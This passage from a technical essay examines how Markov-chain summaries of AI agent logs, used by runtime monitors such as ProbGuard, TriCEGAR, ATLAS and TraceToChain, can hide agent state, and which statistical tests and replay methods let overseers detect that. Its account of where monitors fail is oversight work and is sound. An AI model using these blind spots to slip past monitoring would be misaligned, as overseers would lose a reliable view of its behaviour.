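They attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the higher thresholds and partly to estimation error. Coarse labels may also contribute, because all full states with the same label get the same probability and so trigger the alarm at the same threshold. For example, a car about to yield and a car about to pull out get the same warning if the answers to the questions are the same. In a left-turn scenario, the estimated risk of a collision was 47.15% for a slow car with no priority traffic ahead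 and 56.78% when another vehicle had priority, so the probabilities of staying safe were 0.53 and 0.43. Neither label triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.3, only the second does at 0.5, and both do at 0.7.

Wang and colleagues add some memory to the state for rules with a deadline. One rule requires a car to start within 10 seconds of a green light if nothing is in the way, so they attach a countdown to the label, which makes the time left part of the state. But the fitted chance of moving off stays the same throughout the countdown.

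ProbGuard also has a statistical guarantee that limits the likely error in its estimated probability of staying safe. To keep that error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs instead of 30. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments test usefulness and do not certify the chains, and that the guarantees "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

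This limitation matters because the guarantee assumes that the labels follow a Markov chain. If they don't, collecting more runs only makes the weighted average more precise. For the agent that read short and long files, that average would still have been wrong for both kinds of file.

### States chosen to predict the next action

AgentGuard, as Koohestani and colleagues describe it, fits a Markov decision process while an agent runs and uses it to compute the probability of events such as success. Developers have to define its states by hand and revise them whenever the agent or its tools change. TriCEGAR builds the states from logs instead. At each tool call it saves variables that the developer has selected, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. It then grows a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the yes-or-no question that best predicts the next tool. For a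 group of saved states $B$ and a question $\pi$ that divides it into $B_{\text{yes}}$ and $B_{\text{no}}$, the gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(B,\pi) = H(A \mid B) - \sum_{b \in \{\text{yes},\,\text{no}\}} \frac{|B_b|}{|B|}\, H(A \mid B_b),$$

where $A$ is the next tool call. Each split therefore removes some of the aggregation randomness in the agent's next action. For the fixed-schedule agent, asking whether it has tested more than once would remove the whole bit of uncertainty at "test".

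A Markov decision process also has to predict where each action leads, and the tree doesn't check this. Koohestani and colleagues classify their method as model-irrelevance, also called bisimulation. But two states can easily share a next action and still differ in their rewards or transitions.

Suppose an agent always runs an unreliable test twice. On half of its projects the test passes with probability 0.9 each time, and on the other half with probability 0.1. A question that separates the projects says nothing about the next tool, so the tree leaves them merged:

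| | Chance that one test passes | Chance of at least one pass in two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable projects | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Unreliable projects | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Merged model | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If success means at least one pass, TriCEGAR would report 0.75 as the highest chance of success achievable with any choice of tools, but the real chance is higher for the reliable projects. The paper's appendix suggests that the tree could instead predict the rest of the run or whether the run ends in a violation, which would help in cases like this one.

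To test TriCEGAR, Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal runs of random file reads and writes, and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies. TriCEGAR detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reads and writes, but it also raised many false alarms about the balance. The researchers suggest that some of the states were too general.

The scoring formula may be partly responsible. TriCEGAR flags a run if the sum of $\log P(s' \mid s, a)$ over its steps is unusually low, where $a$ is the tool and $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after. The formula scores the state each tool led to, but not how often the agent chose that tool, so the balance of reads and writes can affect the score only through its effect on the states.

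A planned extension, not yet built when the paper appeared in January 2026, would use the logs to find states that need splitting. If the model predicts a path to failure that appears nowhere in the logs, the program would split a state on that path. For the fixed-schedule agent, it could find that no run went from the first test to a submission, and separate the two tests. This step would need some care, because a path missing from the logs may be rare rather than impossible.

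### Is ATLAS's 30% branch a matter of chance?

ATLAS allows one label to stand for several states. A language model proposes categories for an agent's actions and their results, merges the ones that mean the same thing, and labels each step. The model sees the entire run while doing this, so later steps may influence the labels it gives earlier ones. A state-merging algorithm then arranges the runs as a tree and joins points that have similar continuations. Two steps with the same label can remain separate if their histories lead to different futures, so with enough runs the fixed-schedule agent's two tests would become two states.

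The difficulty is the small amount of data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run, so each chain has at most 400 steps. One chain has 57 states, which gives an average of at most about seven visits per state.

In another chain, the agent reaches a state where it has already found what it needs to finish the task. It finishes immediately in 30% of cases and explores further in 70%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call the further exploration inefficient and say they don't know exactly why it happens. The agent may sample different words in different runs. But its choice may also depend on its earlier attempts and the exact output of its last command, which are in its context but mostly missing from the labels.

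Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the route to this state affects what the agent does next. If every run passes through the state once, 30% means six runs, and the 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54%. Suppose that ten runs arrive by one route and ten by another, and that the agent finishes immediately in five of the first ten but only one of the second ten. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. An algorithm that merges states unless there is strong evidence against it would probably merge the two routes, even if the route does have an effect. The 30% and 70% probabilities give 0.88 bits of entropy, but this chain can't show how much of it is residual.

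Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested their chains by using them to advise smaller models on the same machines. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without advice and in 23 of 60 when a program followed the chain and suggested one action at a time. This shows that the chains contain useful knowledge about how to complete these tasks, but it is weak evidence about the original agent's choice probabilities, because good advice depends on which actions work, not on how often the agent took them.

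In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) build a "digital twin" of agents that diagnose computer failures, and it has the same limitation. They designed three sets of states by hand. In the simplest, the state lists which parts of the system the agent currently considers healthy, broken, or affected by another fault. They used the twin to learn a policy for advising the agent. Two of the three designs significantly improved its diagnoses, and adding hidden states from a hidden Markov model seemed to help a little more. But the 819 training runs came from at least six language models, so the twin's transition probabilities need not match those of any one agent.

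### A relationship that has to last seven hours

Some summaries describe how agents interact. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* tracks pairs of agents across ten runs of a simulated social network with 50 agents. Each hour, a pair has one of four labels: never in contact, in contact for one to six hours in a row, in contact for seven or more (sustained contact), or formerly in contact. A pair with the one-to-six-hour label has a fitted probability per hour of 0.042 of moving to sustained contact and 0.565 of losing contact.

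A new pair needs six more hours of contact to reach the seven-hour label, but in the fitted chain it can reach it after one more hour. The chain gives the correct share of new pairs whose contact becomes sustained, 0.042/(0.042 + 0.565), or about 7%. But in the chain, those pairs take an average of only 1.6 more hours to get there.

The one-to-six-hour label also hides the fact that the chance of a pair staying in contact rises with each hour, to about 0.9 after seven. The paper describes this as reinforcement, but pairs that differed from the start would produce the same pattern, as in the sociologists' job records. Twenty-three pairs formed lasting relationships in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept its number of partners but been paired at random. This suggests that the pairs did differ from the start, so some of the apparent reinforcement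 may be selection.

The researchers repeated their analysis with thresholds from four to ten hours and found that 32 of 37 measures were stable across the ten runs. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on a particular threshold or run, but the measures could also be stable if the labels weren't Markov, because an average over a stable mix of pairs is stable too.

### Activities without a fixed order

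People who work in process mining, which reconstructs how an organization works from its computer records, have long used similar diagrams. In a *directly-follows graph*, an arrow runs from one activity to another if the second ever came immediately after the first. Each arrow shows how often this happened, and dividing that count by the total for all arrows leaving the same activity gives a fitted chain. In a 2019 guide for practitioners, the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst warned that these graphs can mislead when activities have no fixed order or when software hides the less frequent parts.

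Suppose a coding agent edits a file, runs a style check and a test in either order, and then submits. If both orders are equally common, half of the runs go from the style check to the test, and the other half go from the style check to submission. The test is likewise followed by the style check in half of the runs and by submission in the rest. The graph therefore contains a loop between the two checks, although no run repeats either one. In simulations from the fitted chain, half of the runs would submit after only one check, and a quarter would perform three or more.

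Now suppose the style check comes first in 90% of runs. If the software hides arrows below 15%, the graph loses the other order and shows only a straight line from edit to style check to test to submission. Hiding an activity can be just as misleading. If an analyst deletes the style check from the finished graph, the arrow from edit to test still shows 10%, even though the test is the next visible step after the edit in every run. Deleting the style check from the records and counting again would give the correct figure of 100%.

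## Which tests on recorded runs can expose an artifact?

When a label hides something that affects the agent's next step, the records often contain evidence of it. For example, earlier labels may help predict the next one, or runs may end later than the fitted chain implies. Statisticians have tests for these and several other signs, but each test misses some artifacts.

### Order tests

An order test compares a chain that uses the last $k$ labels with one that uses the last $k+1$. Take the original reading agent, which picks a short or a long file and returns to writing with probability 0.9 or 0.1 after each page. If its labels were Markov, the chance of writing next would be the same after the first page as after later ones. A log with 100 spells of reading would typically contain these counts:

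| Last two labels | Next label is "write" | Next label is "read" | Expected if the labels were Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, read | 50 | 50 | 18 and 82 |
| Read, read | 50 | 406 | 82 and 374 |

The chi-square statistic measures the mismatch:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} \approx 85$$

With Markov labels, it would exceed 3.84 in only about one log in twenty. Even ten spells of reading would typically give about 8.5.

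A *likelihood-ratio test* uses the same counts. Let $\ell_k$ be the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting chain of order $k$ gives to the record. The statistic is

$$G = 2(\ell_{k+1} - \ell_k) = 2N \ln 2 \,(H_k - H_{k+1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions and $H_k$ is the fitted entropy of the next label, in bits, given the last $k$ labels. For the reading agent, $G$ is about 70. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, discuss how the two kinds of test are related. The usual thresholds for both are approximations that hold for long records, and *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) offers an alternative that doesn't need them.

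Entropies of this kind exist for real agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* estimates them for two sets of coding runs and for Mind2Web, a collection of web-browsing tasks:

| Bits of uncertainty about the next label | No earlier label | Last label | Last two | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

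The paper concludes that an agent's previous action mostly determines its next one. That seems too strong for SWE-agent, where also knowing the label before that removes a quarter of the uncertainty that a first-order chain leaves. For Mind2Web, the estimated uncertainty rises from 0.74 to 0.79 with the second label. The rise must come from the estimation, because extra information can't make the next label harder to predict on average. One possible cause is that the second estimate leaves out the first steps of each run, which lack enough history.

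### Small logs and large ones

With $m$ labels there are $m^k$ possible histories of length $k$, and each needs $m-1$ free probabilities. A chain of order $k$ therefore has $m^k(m-1)$ of them. *Artificial Rosetta Stone* (2026), a paper about modeling Indian ragas, lists the numbers for seven labels, and the same formula gives those for 25:

| Order | Free probabilities with 7 labels | With 25 labels |
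|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 600 |
| 2 | 294 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 2,058 | 375,000 |
| 4 | 14,406 | 9,375,000 |

A higher-order chain fits the same transitions at least as well as a lower-order one, even if the labels are pure noise, so analysts usually choose the order with AIC or BIC, scores that penalize extra parameters. In a small log, however, the penalty alone can determine the choice. Suppose a log has seven labels and 400 steps, the most that any ATLAS chain could have. Going from order one to order two adds 252 probabilities, which raises the penalty by 504 points with AIC and about 1,510 with BIC. To offset that, knowing the label two steps back would have to remove 0.91 bits of uncertainty per step for AIC and 2.72 bits for BIC. Seven labels have at most 2.81 bits of entropy, so BIC would practically always choose the first-order chain, whatever the agent did.

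Researchers in other fields have the same difficulty. *Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (2025) stops at order two because a third-order model of 12 notes has 19,008 free probabilities, and most of the pieces have fewer notes than that. *Information-theoretic analysis of temporal dependence in discrete stochastic processes* (2025) proposes a different estimator, based on gains in predictability. On simulated sequences of 100 to 300 steps with two labels, the estimator found the true order more often than AIC or BIC in nearly every case.

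Large logs create the opposite problem, because an improvement too small to matter to an overseer can still be statistically significant. With two labels and 174,000 steps, an improvement of 0.001 bits per step gives $G \approx 241$, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99. The size of the improvement in bits is therefore more informative than the test result. The choice of order can also depend on the criterion. If the SWE-agent entropies came from 174,000 steps with 25 labels, comparing the second-order chain with the first-order one would give $G \approx 63{,}000$. The penalty for the extra parameters would be 28,800 under AIC and about 174,000 under BIC, so order two would score better under AIC and order one under BIC.

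### Dependence without a known cause

Rejecting a first-order or memoryless chain doesn't show where the dependence comes from. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) labeled each turn of a conversation by whether a language model showed some behavior, such as refusing to answer. They added the probability that the behavior, once present, is present again on the next turn to the probability that, once absent, it stays absent. This sum is 1 if the previous label makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three models and six data sets, with values near 1.6 for refusal and 1.1 for made-up facts. Labels from two and three turns back mattered less, but not negligibly.

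Simhi and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the conversation so far. But they grouped similar questions to keep each conversation on one topic, and similar questions could all prompt refusals even if the model's earlier answers had no effect. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits both explanations. Asking each question on its own would help to distinguish the two, much as separate baselines help to distinguish habit from lasting differences between people.

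### TraceToChain

The most complete set of checks designed for language-model agents is TraceToChain, a pipeline that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced in April 2026. It first describes each step by features such as tool type, whether the step is a retry, and any error code, or by features from a language encoder. It then groups the steps using Ward's method, which starts with each step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. To choose how many clusters to keep, the pipeline measures how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the next nearest one.

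Next, the pipeline counts transitions, adding one to each count, and includes two final states, success and failure. It also gives an interval for each probability. In the paper's example data, a typical 95% interval was about 0.11 wide. The fitted chain then has to pass two tests. The first compares orders one and two with

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(p_2 - p_1),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the numbers of free probabilities. A negative value rejects the first-order chain. The second is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the time to success. For every number of steps $d$, it compares the share of successful runs that had finished by step $d$ with the share that the chain predicts, and it rejects the chain if the largest gap is too big to be chance.

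The paper reports three controlled trials of these tests:

| Source of the runs | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 sets of runs from a first-order chain | Both tests accepted every set |
| 15 sets of runs from a second-order chain | The timing test rejected 0% and AIC rejected 100% |
| 7 sets of runs sampled from chains that the pipeline had fitted | Both tests accepted every set |

The timing test missed the second-order chains because it uses only the times at which successful runs end. Earlier labels can change a run's route without changing its length much.

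In a further trial, the researchers generated 400 runs in the style of each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of them, and predicted the other half. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was never off by more than 0.053. But these runs also came from true Markov chains, with noise added to the features. The trials show that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain when there is one and can detect one kind of second-order dependence, but none tests whether a real agent's labels are Markov. The paper acknowledges this and leaves runs from two widely used benchmarks for future work, because the step-level features it needs were not yet available for them.

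The paper also has a check for hidden differences between conditions, which uses repeated trials. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.5 on the other half, so its overall success rate is 0.7. If three attempts at a task were independent draws at that rate, all three would succeed with probability $0.7^3 = 0.34$. The true figure is $(0.9^3 + 0.5^3)/2 = 0.43$. In general, if $p$ is the success rate under a condition that all $k$ attempts share, then

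$$E[p^k] \ge (E[p])^k,$$

with equality for $k \ge 2$ only if $p$ never varies. For two attempts, the excess is exactly the variance of $p$. An excess of all-success sets therefore indicates that the records pool different conditions, as the records of the two kinds of retrying agent did. It doesn't identify the condition, and tasks that differ in difficulty will almost always produce some excess. The check also misses any condition that changes from one attempt to the next, such as the load on a server.

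### An agent that passes the order check

The fixed-schedule agent produces the opposite result from the second-order chains. Its last three labels determine the next one, but its last two predict it no better than the last label alone. AIC therefore selects the first-order chain, however many runs the log contains.

Comparing a first-order chain with a third-order chain would expose the error, given enough runs. In 100 runs, the third-order chain fits better by 277 points, because it predicts with certainty 200 steps to which the first-order chain gives even odds. But with four labels (edit, test, submit and a start marker), it has 192 free probabilities instead of 12, so its AIC penalty is 360 points larger. The better fit would outweigh the extra AIC penalty after 130 runs and the extra BIC penalty after about 510. An analyst who counted probabilities only for histories that occur in the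 log would need five runs.

The chain fitted to this agent clearly fails the timing test. If submitting counts as success, the chain predicts that half of the runs end after one test, but none do. The largest gap between prediction and data is therefore 0.5, while the 5% threshold for 100 runs is about 0.14. Ten runs would be enough to detect a gap this large. TraceToChain would reject the chain because it requires a chain to pass both tests.

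### Predicting several steps ahead

Chemists who simulate molecules have long experience with this problem. A simulation records the positions of all the atoms, and the chemists divide the possible shapes of the molecule into regions and fit a Markov chain to the moves between them. They count moves over a fixed interval called the *lag time*, $\tau$. If the regions are Markov at that lag, the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation holds:

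$$T(k\tau) = T(\tau)^k$$

The left side is the matrix of transition probabilities counted directly over $k$ intervals, and the right side is the fitted chain's prediction of that matrix.

Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, turn this equation into a test. For runs that start in a chosen set of regions, they compare the observed and predicted chances of being in that set after each multiple of $\tau$, and check whether the differences are within statistical error. In one example, a particle wanders between two valleys separated by a hill. With one region for each valley, the chain's predictions were badly wrong at a lag of 100 steps, good at 500 and excellent at 2,000. With six regions, four of them dividing up the hilltop, the predictions were within statistical error at a lag of 100.

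The two-region chain fails at short lags because a particle that has just crossed the hill is still near the top and often goes back. In one calculation, 5% of particles had crossed after 250 steps. The chain counted them as settled in the new valley and predicted that 9.5% would be there after 500 steps, but only 8.8% were. A longer lag gives particles time to settle. This remedy is more limited for agents, because their runs are short and a file or plan can influence everything that follows.

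A related check uses *implied timescales*. If $\lambda_i(\tau)$ is an eigenvalue of $T(\tau)$, the corresponding process in the molecule dies away over a time

$$t_i = -\frac{\tau}{\ln \lambda_i(\tau)}.$$

For a Markov chain, $t_i$ is the same at every lag. In the two-valley example, the slowest timescale came within 3% of its true value at a lag of about 2,000 steps with two regions and 500 with six. Prinz and colleagues use curves of $t_i$ against lag to choose a lag, but warn that a stable timescale "is not a test of Markovianity", because the eigenvectors would have to be stable too. Bacallado, Chodera and Pande also note in *Bayesian comparison of Markov models of molecular dynamics with detailed balance constraint* (2009) that statistics based on eigenvalues often have large uncertainties.

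For agents too, whether a check exposes an error depends on how many steps ahead the prediction is. After "test", the fixed-schedule agent's fitted chain predicts another test two steps later with probability 1/2. This is correct on average, because another test always comes two steps after the first test and never two steps after the second. All of the chain's other two-step predictions are also correct. The error appears four steps ahead, where the chain gives a probability of 1/4 and the true share is zero. Prinz and colleagues recommend checking every multiple of the lag for which there is data, partly because errors that are small at first can grow.

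Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, applied a two-step version of this test to language models. They sorted the sentences of a model's reasoning into a few hidden modes, based on its internal activity, and measured the relative difference between the observed two-step matrix and $T^2$, the matrix a first-order chain predicts. For reasoning models, the difference was mostly smaller than for randomly shuffled sequences, and a first-order chain had a better BIC than a second-order one in most runs. This is weak support for a first-order chain. A better comparison would be with sequences simulated from the fitted chain, which show how large the difference should be if the chain is right. The fixed-schedule agent would also pass both the two-step test and the BIC comparison.

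A small discrepancy can even indicate a poor model. *Learning Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Dynamics in Financial Time Series via Neural Parameterization* (2026) compares direct five-step predictions of market movements with chains of one-step predictions. The two differed on average by 0.140 for a model that used the market's recent state and by only 0.022 for one that ignored it. Similarly, a summary that gives every step of an agent the same label satisfies the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation exactly.

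### Tests for sequential decisions

The tests so far use labels from a short list. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed one for numerical measurements combined with actions. If the present state and action contain everything relevant, the error in predicting the next state from them should be unrelated to the error in guessing the previous state from them. Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $X_t$ the state together with the action. In its simplest form, the test averages the product

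$$\big\{e^{i\mu^\top S_{t+1}} - \hat\varphi(\mu \mid X_t)\big\}\big\{e^{i\nu^\top X_{t-1}} - \hat\psi(\nu \mid X_t)\big\}$$

over all steps and runs. The complex exponentials allow it to detect any kind of dependence, not just correlation, and $\hat\varphi$ and $\hat\psi$ are the predictions of two machine-learning models. The test statistic is the largest such average, suitably scaled, over many random values of $\mu$ and $\nu$ and several gaps between past and future. The average should be near zero under the Markov property if either model is accurate, even if the other is not.

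They used eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state for each hour covered blood sugar, meals and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. With one, two and three hours of history as the state, the p-values were 0, 0 and 0.001. With four hours, the p-value was 0.068, above their threshold of 0.01, so they stopped there and called the process fourth-order. An insulin policy based on four hours also had the best estimated results of the ten history lengths they tried. But the test assumes that all six people follow the same process. Lasting differences between them could also make older measurements informative, as they did in the job records.

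In another trial, a tiger hides behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. Every past noise gives some information about the tiger's position, so no fixed number of recent noises is enough to make the process Markov. With up to ten steps of history in the state, the test rejected the Markov property at a 10% threshold more than half of the time in nearly all cases. When the state included the tiger's true position, the rejection rate fell to about the level expected by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest that if the test keeps rejecting as history is added, the process probably has a hidden state.

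Another approach compares two ways of estimating future reward. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, start from a standard family of estimators called TD($\lambda$). At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate for a label is the average of the total rewards that actually followed it. At $\lambda = 0$, it is the next reward plus the estimated value of the next label, which is correct only if the labels are Markov. The *lambda discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of $\lambda$,

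$$\Lambda = \lVert Q^{\lambda_1} - Q^{\lambda_2} \rVert,$$

where $Q$ lists the value of every action under every label.

Their main example is a T-shaped maze. The color of the first square, blue or red, shows whether the goal is up or down at the far junction, but the junction looks the same either way. If the goal is worth 1 point, there is no discounting, and the agent goes up two-thirds of the time, runs that start on blue earn 2/3 on average and runs that start on red earn 1/3. The one-step estimate gives 1/2 for both because it passes through the junction, where the two cases mix. If the agent went up exactly half of the time, both methods would give 1/2 and the comparison would miss the problem. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy based on the labels gives a nonzero discrepancy, almost every such policy does, so these coincidences are rare.

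An overseer can choose the reward to match a question about the agent. With 1 point for each test and no discounting, the one-step estimate for the fixed-schedule agent is an average of one more test after "test". The actual average is 1/2, because one more test follows the first and none follows the second. This discrepancy exposes the fixed-schedule agent too.

The discrepancy can also miss a hidden state. In an environment called Parity Check, the agent sees two colors in turn and should then go up only if they match. Every observation has an average future reward of zero, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Adding one bit of memory, even with random rules for updating it, almost always revealed the hidden state. Allen and colleagues also trained agents to reduce the discrepancy in four large tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with a limited view. These agents did better than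 those trained without this goal.

### Adding finer features

Every test so far uses only the labels, actions or measurements already in the summary. The *predictive-gain test* adds something that the summary leaves out, such as the result of a test or the length of a file, and checks whether predictions improve on new runs. If $F$ is the extra feature and is part of the full state, the gain can't exceed the aggregation randomness:

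$$H(Z' \mid Z) - H(Z' \mid Z, F) \le I(Z'; X \mid Z)$$

For the agent that usually follows the test result, adding that result would remove all 0.53 bits of aggregation randomness at "test".

This test can expose an artifact even when the others can't. For example, if the agent that picks files afresh starts by writing, its labels are Markov, but the length of the current file would still improve predictions at "read".

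The analyst should hold out whole runs, and preferably whole tasks, because steps from one run share details that a flexible model can memorize. The feature must also come from before the step it predicts, because a feature that uses later information can create a false gain. Shuffling is a useful control. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentences, the gain in fit from their hidden modes became negative in every setting they tested, so the extra modes didn't improve the fit automatically. For one small reasoning model on school mathematics, the gain fell from 0.049 to −0.250.

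Choosing which features to try is a matter of judgment. *Optimized parameter selection reveals trends in Markov state models for protein folding* compares many models of twelve proteins. It recommends testing on held-out data but warns that precise predictions of how fast proteins fold depend on the chosen features. If the features tried don't improve prediction, the right one may be missing, or the prediction model may be too simple to use it.

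### Agents that pass every test

With enough runs, the invented agents from earlier sections would give these results. The timing test uses either the time to submission or the length of a stretch of reading. The last column assumes an ordinary prediction model with access to the log.

| | Order one against two | Timing | Two-step prediction | Lambda discrepancy | Finer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
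| Fixed-schedule agent | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails (number of tests so far) |
| Original reading agent | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails (length of file) |
| Agent that picks files afresh | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails (length of file) |
| Scrambling agent | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Coin-flipping agent | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

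Only the coin-flipping agent should pass every test. An ordinary model would not discover the scrambling agent's fixed calculation, even with the inputs in the log, so that agent's 1 bit of aggregation randomness looks residual. Replay from a saved state would distinguish the two agents, because the scrambling agent would make the same choice every time.

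## What can an overseer learn by running the agent again?

Replay lets an overseer see what else the agent could have done from a given point. The overseer saves a full state, restarts the agent from it many times, and counts how often each action follows. A log usually contains each full state only once, with the one action that followed it, so it can't show this.

Each replay needs a fresh random seed. If the overseer restored the old seed as well, the coin-flipping agent would get the same toss every time and look deterministic.

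### Splitting the variance

Let $A$ be 1 if the agent takes a given action and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of that action in full state $x$. For all the visits to a label $z$, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A \mid z) = E\big[p(X)(1-p(X)) \mid z\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(p(X) \mid z\big).$$

The first term is the average variance within a state and the second is the variance between states. They correspond to residual randomness and aggregation randomness in the entropy split.

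Suppose an overseer picks 20 visits to "test" at random, saves the full state at each, and replays each state 10 times. If the agent edits half of the time overall, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It can divide in several ways:

| Chance of an edit | Variance within states | Variance between states | Expected variance of the observed averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in half of the states, 0 in the others | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
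| 0.9 in half of the states, 0.1 in the others | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.169 |
| 1/2 in every state | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 |

In the last row, the states are identical, but their observed averages still differ. Ten tosses of a fair coin often give four or six heads, so the averages have a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025 from sampling alone. To correct for this, let $\hat p_i$ be the share of the $m$ replays from state $i$ in which the agent took the action, and let $\bar p$ be the mean of these shares over all $n$ states. The estimates are

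$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad B = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (\hat p_i - \bar p)^2 - \frac{W}{m},$$

where $W$ is the variance within states and $B$ the variance between them. For the coin-flipping agent, $B$ is zero on average, with a typical error of about 0.008, so 200 replays easily distinguish it from the other two. $B$ can come out slightly negative, which just means that the replays show no difference between the states.

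Without the correction, an overseer would overestimate how much the states differ. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks and calculated the share of the variance in correctness that lies between questions. For GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test of general assistants, this share fell from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.304 with 64. They explain that estimates of the variance between questions are too high when there are few trials. Their formula doesn't subtract $W/m$, which alone would make the share fall from about 0.48 to 0.30.

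They also show that for a fixed number of trials, the most precise estimate of average accuracy comes from using as many questions as possible, with few trials of each. Separating the two variances requires more trials per question. If the overseer used 100 states with two replays each, the typical error in $B$ for the coin-flipping agent would be 0.025, three times as large as with 20 states and 10 replays.

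### The swap test

The variance split shows whether a label merges unlike states, but not which states they are. To find out, an overseer can take two histories that end in the same label, replay each repeatedly, and compare the distributions of what follows. If the label contained everything relevant, the distributions would match apart from sampling error, so a clear difference is direct evidence that the label merges unlike states.

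If an overseer replayed the reading agent ten times from a visit to a short file and ten times from a visit to a long one, the agent would typically return to writing in nine of the short-file replays and one of the long-file replays. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. The comparison works equally well for the agent that picks files afresh, even though its labels can pass every test of the Markov property.

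Replay also lets the overseer choose the sample size. In the example based on ATLAS, the agent finished immediately in five of ten runs by one route and one of ten by another, too few runs to tell the routes apart. If the overseer replayed a state on each route 50 times and the proportions held, the counts would be 25 and 5, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in ten thousand. This would show that the two saved states differ, but they may differ in more than their route. To attribute the difference to the route, the overseer would need to replay several states from each.

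An overseer can also find the cause by changing one part of the history at a time. Dubiński and colleagues did this when they replaced "road trip" with "fishing trip" and left the rest of the remark unchanged. With longer histories, such changes can easily produce a combination that the agent would never encounter in practice, and its behavior there may not be informative.

Even if the two distributions match, the agent could behave differently later from each state. For example, an agent's plan at step 3 might settle whether it runs tests at step 6. Two states saved after step 4, one with testing in the plan and one without, would both lead to another edit at step 5. The overseer would see the difference only by comparing longer continuations. Comparing every pair of states can also produce false differences. Twenty states make 190 pairs, and at a 5% significance threshold, up to nine or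 ten of them would seem to differ by chance.

### What replays of real agents have found

Replays suggest that language-model agents behave deterministically at many steps and randomly at others. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* estimates the chance that two replays from the same state give different actions. If $n_u$ of the $n$ replays took action $u$, the estimate is

$$\hat D = 1 - \frac{\sum_u n_u(n_u-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

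This measure also works when there are more than two possible actions. With only two, its expected value is $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance within the state. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 32 fresh responses from each of 64 saved states. In 41 of those states, all 32 responses led to the same action. Those states may still not be deterministic, because getting the same action 32 times is compatible with a probability of up to 9% for some other action.

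In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent eight times from each of 190 points. The next action varied at some points and was effectively fixed at others. Where it was fixed, they substituted a different action and ran it, because replay can't show what would follow an action the agent never takes.

Randomness can also enter at the final step. *Divergent Paths* describes agents that play a doctor, question a simulated patient and then give a diagnosis. The researchers kept each history fixed and resampled only the diagnosis, ten times. Depending on the model, the result was always the same for 40–61% of histories, while 17–34% clearly produced both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In those mixed cases, the randomness is residual, because an overseer could not predict the outcome even with a perfect record of the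 agent's earlier steps.

### Where the variation between replays comes from

Replays can differ for several reasons, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) groups by where they enter: the sampling of words, the construction of the context, and the responses of tools and the environment. An overseer can separate them by holding more and more fixed:

| What the overseer holds fixed | What can still vary |
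|---|---|
| The saved state | Sampled words, rounding, tool outputs |
| Also the tool outputs | Sampled words, rounding |
| Also the random seed | Rounding |
| Also the order of the arithmetic | Nothing |

An overseer can rerun the agent using recorded tool outputs only as long as the agent repeats its original commands. Once the agent issues a new command, the log contains no output for it, and the overseer needs a working copy of the environment.

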